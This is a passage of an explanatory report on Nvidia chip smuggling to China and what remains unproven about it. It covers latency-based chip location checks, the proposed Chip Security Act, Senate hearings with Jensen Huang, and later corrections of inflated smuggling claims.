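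DeepSeek has mostly stayed out of this argument and relied on its technical papers instead. The Chinese government usually answers that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold China back. Neither the company nor the government has published records that would show how many restricted chips DeepSeek has, and the government has no obvious interest in helping American officials enforce a rule it rejects.

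### Remedies that would also produce evidence

Several proposed measures against smuggling would also let people answer some of the factual questions. The most discussed is location verification, in which a trusted server sends a chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to return it. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware before sending it back.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Even at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hong Kong or on the Chinese mainland.

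A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because busy networks and indirect routes also add delay. The method can show that a chip is near a server, but it can't show by itself that the chip has gone to China. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location, though perhaps not enough to tell which side of a border it is on. A chip that is switched off or still in its box doesn't reply, and anyone who managed to copy a chip's key could have another computer reply in its place. The method also doesn't identify the person using the chip, who may be in Beijing while the chip is in Malaysia.

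Even so, counting the chips that failed to respond would have been useful. If every H100 sold outside China had been required to respond to such checks from the start, that count would have set an upper limit on how many H100s smugglers could have taken. A count below 50,000 would have ruled out Wang's claim.

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, is optional. Honest customers can use it to prove where their chips are, but smugglers won't install it. CNAS has proposed that companies notify BIS when they move more than 100 chips, or about a dozen ordinary servers. Smugglers would ignore that rule too, but officials could punish them for failing to give notice without proving that the chips reached China.

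| Measure | What it could have helped settle | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory location checks | How many of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips were still in Southeast Asia; whether 50,000 smuggled H100s were possible | Which lab had the missing chips and what it did with them |
| Nvidia's optional software | Megaspeed's denial, if it had agreed to install it | Anything about an unwilling customer |
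| Notice of moves above 100 chips | Whether Megaspeed had moved chips to other sites; whether the Malaysian broker's 2,400 H100s left with anyone's knowledge | Small dealers, and smugglers who filed nothing |

None of these measures would have shown which chips trained V3 or V4. They also couldn't have checked DeepSeek's H800s, which Nvidia had sold to China legally.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, a month after the House committee's report recommended location verification for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

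The bill's value as a source of evidence depends on which mechanism the department chooses. The options include location signals, inspections and written statements from companies, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains. A written statement would add little in a case like Megaspeed's, since Megaspeed already says it has smuggled nothing. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, noticed that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but not random ones. The objection is sensible because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

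The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster admitted that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions, so the claim rests on his word. Nvidia has since told senators about its own location software, which makes his account easier to believe.

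Beijing has reason to resist chip tracking. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20 and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls. Location checks on chips that China buys legally could put off the buyers Nvidia most wants to keep.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members wanted to add them to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, and the final text of the defence bill had not appeared.

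### What senators treated as established

Scott announced his support on the day his committee questioned Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, and the board had reinstated him less than two weeks later. On 1 December he answered House members' questions behind closed doors for more than 11 hours (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia's top lawyer gave testimony the next day that contradicted Huang's, according to The Korea Times.

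In his opening statement at the Senate hearing, Scott stated as fact that "our national security was jeopardized", and that it still was. He was more careful about the chips themselves, speaking of "troubling reports" that companies were diverting them and later saying "if advanced chips are going to China", according to Hendrix's transcript. He gave no number and did not mention DeepSeek. Warren treated it as settled that Huang had lied to justify his sales to China, but said only that he had "perhaps" lied to regulators.

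Both parties could safely treat smuggling as real because Huang admitted that it occurs. He placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The senators could not establish how many chips had gone to China or who had received them.

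They also couldn't establish how hard the government had looked. Warren asked Huang whether any federal official had questioned him about smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." She contrasted this with a statement by President Trump, who she said had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by anyone. If Trump meant anyone at all, he was wrong, because defendants in the Hao Global and Supermicro cases had already pleaded guilty.

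Senators also wanted to hear from Nvidia's board and from Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls, NPR reported. The committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear on 17 December to explain how Nvidia's chips had kept reaching China. He had told senators nearly two years earlier that DeepSeek had found a way around the rules.

### Corrections

Some people publicly corrected their mistakes. Amodei changed "H100s" to "Hopper" within days, and SemiAnalysis rejected the inflated version of its estimate. Huang withdrew his denial of smuggling only after about a year and a half, by which time prosecutors had charged several people with smuggling.

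Wang does not appear to have corrected his figure. In November 2025, the official text of the House committee's report still contained the false statement that Singapore had charged three people over exports to DeepSeek. Two months later, the committee cited that report to Lutnick as proof of what DeepSeek's models run on.
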